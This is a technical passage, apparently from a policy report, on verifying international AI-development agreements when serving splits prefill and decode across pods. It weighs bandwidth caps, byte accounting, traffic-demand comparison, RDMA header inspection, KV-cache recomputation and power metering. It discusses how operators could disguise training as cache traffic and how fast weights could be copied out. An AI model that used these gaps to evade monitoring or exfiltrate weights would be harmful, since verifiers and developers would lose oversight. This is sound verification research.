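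On paper, one-way limits therefore keep nearly all the protection of the 1 Mbps cap while allowing split serving. None of the three proposals tested this arrangement, and it has several weak points:

- RDMA transfers need acknowledgments. If the receiving card sends about 70 bytes for every 1 MB message, a 60 Gbps stream produces roughly 0.5 MB of acknowledgments per second, four times the slow-side cap. The limit would have to be higher, or the boundary device would have to answer on the receiver's behalf.
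- A pod that switched between prefill and decode could send gradients in the morning and collect the result in the afternoon, so the agreement would have to make role changes rare and visible.
- Each pod still needs a fast way to load weights. An operator could send out updates over the fast link and bring in new weights when the switch opens every 48 hours. That would leave about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the DiLoCo tests, but shorter loading intervals would make it more practical. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would close this route.
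- Reinforcement learning fits the permitted pattern, because the training pod sends weights one way and mostly text comes back.

The main drawback for honest operators would be lost cache reuse. A prefill pod could not fetch old caches from other pods, and a decode pod could not send a conversation's cache back to a prefill pod, as vLLM's optional two-way mode allows. Each prefill pod would have to store the caches it expects to reuse, and the router would have to send every session back to the same pod. Operators could not use Lucid's random router unless they accepted the extra prefill.

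### Prefill in another data center

Smaller caches have made it practical to send some prompts to a different site for prefill, so the cache leaves the pod and often the building. *Prefill-as-a-Service* examines a prefill cluster of 32 H200 GPUs linked at about 100 Gbps to a second cluster of 64 H20 GPUs. Only prompts with more than 19,400 new tokens, about half of all requests, go to the H200 cluster. The resulting cache traffic averages 13 Gbps.

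The arrangement handled 54% more requests than a single cluster of 96 H20s, but only about 15% more at equal cost. These results come from a model based on measured prefill times, so a live service might do better or worse.

For a verifier, the average of 13 Gbps is a large allowance. It equals the one-way traffic of about 120 pods in Scher and Thiergart's low-communication training run, although the legitimate cache traffic comes from only 32 GPUs. Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let many data centers work as one. A busy cache link between two sites would give an operator an ordinary commercial reason for the connection. An agreement with per-site limits would miss a training run spread across sites unless it counted linked sites together.

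Such a link also undermines the limits some developers place on traffic leaving the data center to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Those limits work because text is much smaller than weights. At 13 Gbps, thieves could copy out a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter in about ten minutes.

The other measure is a network tap, which copies traffic for later checking. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of what the site costs, compared with 0.2 to 1.5% for taps on its internal network. The lower estimate depends on little data crossing the outside connections, but *Prefill-as-a-Service* projects that a site with 10,000 GPUs would send out about 1.8 terabits per second of KV cache.

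Negotiators could forbid cache transfers between data centers. In the one case with published numbers, the operator would lose the 15% gain at equal cost but could still run prefill and decode on separate servers within each site. Operators would lose more if prefill chips became much cheaper than general ones and they had already built separate sites for those chips, so a ban would be easier to agree on before that happens.

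## Checks that could tell cache transfers from training traffic

An agreement that lets operators send KV caches between pods cannot rely on a low bandwidth cap, so the verifier has to examine the traffic more closely. Four checks could help, and each needs more access than the one before. Byte accounting uses traffic counters and the operator's request logs. A comparison with outside demand adds a meter on the site's external connection. Header inspection reads the labels on individual packets, and recomputation requires a copy of the transferred data.

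### Byte accounting

The verifier can calculate how much traffic a declared workload should cause:

Expected bytes = (prompt tokens − tokens whose cache the decode nodes already hold) × bytes per token

Suppose an operator declares 100 requests per second to the 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt has 8,192 tokens, and the decode nodes already hold the cache for half of them. The expected traffic is 100 × 4,096 × 327,680 bytes, or 134 GB per second. If the meters measure 180 GB per second, the operator has to explain the other 46 GB per second. About 50 GPUs would send that much while training the same model with 10-second steps.

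The most likely innocent cause is sessions moving to other decode nodes. A new node lacks the old part of the cache, so the prefill node sends all 2.68 GB instead of half. This would explain the whole gap if it happened to 34% of requests. If the router is designed to keep each session on one node, the 7.6% miss rate from Yoon and Yu's simulation would add only 10 GB per second. A service that sends each request to the least busy node would move sessions far more often, and these moves should appear in its router logs.

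Retries are a weaker explanation. Calabria and colleagues measure packet loss in parts per million, and a network that resent a third of its data would have obvious problems. Network cards also count retransmissions, so the verifier can check those counts. Overload is more plausible, because decode nodes that run out of memory discard caches and may need them again. The IETF draft includes a test that measures this waste at 110% to 200% of the load a service can sustain.

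Traffic from other kinds of parallelism can also account for the gap. For a mixture-of-experts model spread over 96 GPUs, the draft's estimate of expert traffic between servers during decode is about 45 GB per second, almost exactly the size of the gap. But the declared model is dense and has no experts, so expert traffic can explain the gap only if the site also serves a second model that has them.

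Ignoring compression makes the predicted traffic too high rather than too low. If the operator stores the cache in 8 bits, the same requests cause 67 GB per second. A verifier who assumes 16 bits would predict twice that, and would accept 67 GB per second of other traffic as cache transfers. Readings well below the prediction therefore also need an explanation. A match proves little until the verifier has confirmed the number format and the share of each cache that the decode nodes hold.

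Counting bytes over periods of an hour or more avoids most timing errors. A transfer that starts 30 seconds after its prefill may fall into the next period, but such delays shift less than 1% of an hour's bytes. Packet headers add at most another 2%.

Even with these corrections, byte accounting is too coarse to catch low-communication training. In the bandwidth-cap example, each 128-GPU pod sends 13.1 MB per second, or 0.01% of the cache traffic expected here.

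### Comparing traffic with outside demand

Cache traffic should follow user demand, while training does not depend on it. To test this, the verifier records the prompt tokens entering the site and the bytes leaving the prefill nodes, allows for the delay between them, and fits a straight line:

Bytes per second = slope × prompt tokens per second + constant

The slope is the number of cache bytes each prompt token adds to the traffic, and the constant is traffic that does not depend on users. In the example, the slope should be about 164,000 bytes and the constant close to zero. The table shows how the expected traffic differs between two explanations for the 180 GB per second when demand halves at night.

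| Explanation | 100 requests per second | 50 requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| The declared workload | 134 GB/s | 67 GB/s |
| More moved sessions than declared | 180 GB/s | 90 GB/s |
| The declared workload plus steady training | 180 GB/s | 113 GB/s |

A correlation coefficient alone would not show the difference, because adding a constant to one series doesn't change its correlation with another. The verifier has to estimate the constant, which is possible only if demand varies enough.

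The comparison can also expose infrequent gradient exchanges, which are hard to recognize on a single link. Two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model that exchange 16-bit gradients send 280 GB in total. If they do this within one second, the site's traffic for that second is about three times what its users' prompts would produce. An exchange spread over many minutes would not stand out.

Several kinds of legitimate work, such as overnight batch jobs, also produce cache traffic that doesn't follow demand. Agents that run inside the data center send prompts that never cross the outside connection. A prefill pool with a long queue produces cache at a constant rate regardless of how many new requests arrive. The verifier could ask for logs of internal and queued jobs, but would then rely more on what the operator reports.

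### Packet headers

Counters give only totals. The headers of RDMA packets describe individual transfers, and a device that reads them does not have to store any users' text. The IETF draft sets out a reference format for cache transfers over Ethernet, in which the prefill node writes into the decode node's memory. These fields matter most to a verifier:

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| UDP destination port | 4791 for the common form of RDMA over Ethernet | Separates RDMA from ordinary traffic |
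| Operation code | The type of operation, and whether the packet is the first, a middle or the last one | Marks where each write starts and ends |
| Destination queue pair | The number of the receiving connection | Groups packets that belong together |
| DMA length | The size of the write in bytes | Gives the declared size without counting packets |
| Virtual address | The place in the receiver's memory | Shows whether transfers reuse the same buffers |

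Network cards commonly split a write into packets of about 4,096 bytes, and only the first packet contains the write's total length. A 64 KiB cache block takes 16 packets, so the verifier needs to keep one header in 16. The example site would still produce about two million of these headers per second if its software sent every block separately.

Some software attaches a signal to the last packet of a transfer, and that packet has its own operation code. The verifier can use these signals to count finished transfers and compare the count with the number of requests. This works even where flow records merge many transfers into one entry.

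In cache transfers for the 70-billion-parameter model, the declared length of each write should be a whole number of cache blocks, and the lengths for one request should add up to the size of its cache. Buffer addresses may also help, because a training job probably reuses the same buffers at every step, while a decode node assigns whatever blocks are free. This clue needs testing, though, because serving software also recycles memory.

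The operation code does not show what the data is for. According to the draft, expert traffic and deliveries of new weights during reinforcement learning can use the same kind of write as cache transfers. The length field gives the amount of data that follows, but the operator's software determines how the data is divided. Many cache transfers use reads instead of writes. In a read, the length appears in the decode node's request, so the verifier has to record traffic in both directions.

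Encryption can hide much of this information. If it covers the RDMA headers, an observer sees only addresses, packet sizes and times, which is little more than a flow record contains. The draft also covers a newer protocol, Ultra Ethernet Transport, which has an optional security layer. Cankaya's research note on network taps reports that most AI chips other than NVIDIA's do not encrypt the links between accelerators.

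An operator that encrypts cache transfers usually holds the keys and can hand them over after a session ends. The exception is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that hides its keys even from the machine's owner. Later decryption may then be impossible.

### Recomputing a sample of caches

The strongest check tests whether the bytes are the cache of a declared prompt. A cache depends only on the model's weights and the text. In each layer, the software multiplies the layer's input for a token by one fixed matrix of weights to get the token's key, and by another to get its value. The first layer's input comes from a lookup table, and each later layer's input comes from the previous layer's output. Randomness affects which words the model picks for its answer, but not the cache of a given text.

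The check would work as follows:

1. A network tap copies a small random sample of the traffic between machines.
2. The operator identifies each sample by request, layer and token position.
3. A secure verification cluster receives the prompt and the weights, and runs prefill again.
4. The cluster compares the result with the sample and reports whether they match.

A gradient presented as cache would not match the cache recomputed from any declared prompt. Recomputation also tests whether the declared model was used, since another model's weights would produce different numbers. It could also reveal some reinforcement learning, because a cache computed with updated weights would no longer match one recomputed with the old weights.

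Because attention mixes in earlier tokens, an entry in a late layer depends on all the text before it. Cankaya concludes that one slice of a cache can serve as a fingerprint for tens of thousands of tokens. Checking a slice can also take little compute. One Hopper GPU running at half its peak speed can process an 8,192-token prompt on the 70-billion-parameter model in about 2.3 seconds. Checking a slice from layer 20 takes a quarter of that time, because the cluster can stop after 20 of the 80 layers.

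Sampling can find traffic that byte accounting misses. If 0.01% of the bytes belong to low-communication training, about 30,000 random samples have a 95% chance of including some of it. One GPU could recompute 30,000 full prompts in about 20 hours. But if one in a thousand samples of real cache transfers failed to match its recomputed version, the test would produce about 30 false alarms.

### Obstacles to recomputation

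Such mismatches can arise from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so summing the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A GPU splits large sums into parts that it computes in parallel, and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and often the number of requests in the batch.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested whether these differences are predictable by running two common inference programs, unmodified, on rented NVIDIA GPUs. Prefill and decode each gave exactly the same bits on every run when the GPU model, software, number format, batch size and division of work across GPUs stayed the same, even on different physical cards. For prompts above about 4,000 tokens, batch size no longer affected the bits from prefill. This helps because prefill produces most of the cache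 that crosses the network.

The exception was software that lets parallel parts of a computation add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this only in some code for models with integer-quantized weights, and switching to other code solved it. Some of the tests compared key vectors directly, so they are relevant to caches as well as final outputs. However, the key vectors came from the other program, Hugging Face Transformers, because vLLM's public interface exposes only the probabilities of output tokens.

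The verifier may also lack the operator's type of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) describes inference software that fixes the order of calculation and runs 1.8% slower as a result. Its outputs matched in every test on two H100 machines, even when the batch size varied by 20%, but never matched between an A100 and an H100. Cankaya worked around this mismatch with a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several NVIDIA GPUs round numbers. The program reproduced a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model, but most tests covered single blocks of that model, and serving models are much larger.

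Reused caches are harder to reproduce. The cache of a long conversation may combine parts computed hours apart in different batches, and the part for the model's own answers may come from decode, where batch size affects the values more. To reproduce every bit, the operator would have to log how its software computed each part.

A verifier who only wants to tell a cache from a gradient could allow small differences from the expected cache instead of requiring an exact match. In Cankaya's tests, major software updates changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%. A gradient would not resemble the expected cache at all. But any tolerance leaves room for hidden data.

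Exact results matter most if the tap stores only hashes, short fingerprints that change completely when one bit changes. The example site would send 11.6 petabytes of cache per day, far too much to keep for later comparison. Either the operator has to regenerate the sampled data exactly, or the tap has to store the samples instead of just their hashes.

Storing samples raises a secrecy problem, because a cache contains information derived from a user's conversation, and recomputing it requires the prompt and the model's weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes sending the verifier only hashes and letting the operator inspect everything that leaves the device. The operator would later submit the original data to a secure cluster, which neither government should be able to use for spying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI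 Development* says the mutually trusted computing infrastructure needed for this kind of recomputation would be hard to achieve.

That design taps only the site's outside connections, so it would not record a cache transfer inside the site, though it makes smuggling out the results of secret work harder. It also does not cover recomputation. The most specific proposal for internal links comes from Cankaya's research note. Optical splitters would divert 5 to 10% of the light from every fiber leaving a 256-GPU unit, and a switch would connect one randomly chosen fiber at a time to a recording device. The device would capture about 0.01% of the traffic.

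Diverting light weakens the signal, and according to the note, a 10% split would probably cause measurably more link failures. Optical splitters also cannot tap copper cables, which connect the 72 GPUs in some NVIDIA racks. If prefill and decode share such a rack, their cache transfers don't pass through the taps. Google's largest pods hold more than 9,000 accelerators, so an entire frontier training run could stay inside one pod.

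### Power measurements

Power measurements can support the network checks because they do not depend on network equipment or request logs. A meter on a power cable is harder for the operator to falsify than the chip's own readings, which Rahman and Tajdari used.

Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular rise and fall of power as a training job alternates between calculation and communication. In their simulations, a meter with two readings per second was enough to detect this pattern. Of the eight ways they tried to disguise training, the most effective hid up to 73% of five-minute periods, but their method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93 to 267% more computation to reach the same result.

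Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to split serving. The simulated service handled a new prompt only about once every 12 seconds, so it did not resemble a building full of busy prefill machines. The method searched for 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second, a range that excludes a training run with 10-second steps, which has 0.1 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that other loads with a similar cycle would also trigger the detector.

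Kimpson's measurements on a single H200 give more direct evidence. With complete recordings of the declared work, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work.

Kimpson also suggests testing the monitor on known training. The working version flagged all of it, while the version that had silently failed flagged 0.17%. A verifier could test network checks the same way, by having the operator run a short, declared training job.

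### Passing every check at once

If an operator's explanation satisfies one check, another check can test it. To pass off the unexplained 46 GB per second as cache, the operator would have to declare about 140,000 more transferred tokens per second. The demand comparison would show whether matching prompts exist. Prefilling those tokens would also occupy about 40 Hopper GPUs running at half their peak speed, and GPUs doing that work would not be free to train. If they trained instead, the byte counts might still match, but the sampled data would not be the cache of any declared prompt.

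The site's electricity use, as measured by the power meter, must also fit the declared work. Changing a training run to pass one check can slow it down or make it easier to detect with another. A state willing to accept a slow, expensive run could change it more than a company could.

The checks are not fully independent. Several rely on the operator's logs and on the same declaration of model, number format and routing, so one false record can weaken more than one check. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to identify as training with any of the network checks, because its rollouts produce genuine KV caches.

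Combining checks can also increase false alarms. If each of the four checks wrongly flags 1% of honest periods, together they could flag up to 4%. The verifier could use byte accounting and demand to decide where to look more closely. It could still recompute some random samples from traffic that appears normal.

### Tests on hardware

Some parts of these checks have been tested much more than others, and no one has published a trial of the full set on a service that splits prefill and decode across servers.

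| Check | Tested on hardware | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Byte accounting | The cache-size formula, against three models | Matching a live site's traffic to its request logs |
| Outside demand | No known test | The whole method |
| Packet headers | Commercial devices that read headers on links of up to 400 gigabits per second, mainly for financial markets | Separating cache transfers from training |
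| Taps and recomputation | Exact repetition of inference on several NVIDIA GPUs | Recomputing a cache captured from an internal link |
| Power | Supply current of one GPU | A large site with separate prefill and decode machines |

Two servers would be enough for a first trial. They could run a split service and then a training job while a verifier applied all the checks to both workloads. Calabria and colleagues specify a 24-hour serving test that records link use and retransmissions every 15 minutes. A verification trial would need much more frequent readings, along with request logs and some captured cache.
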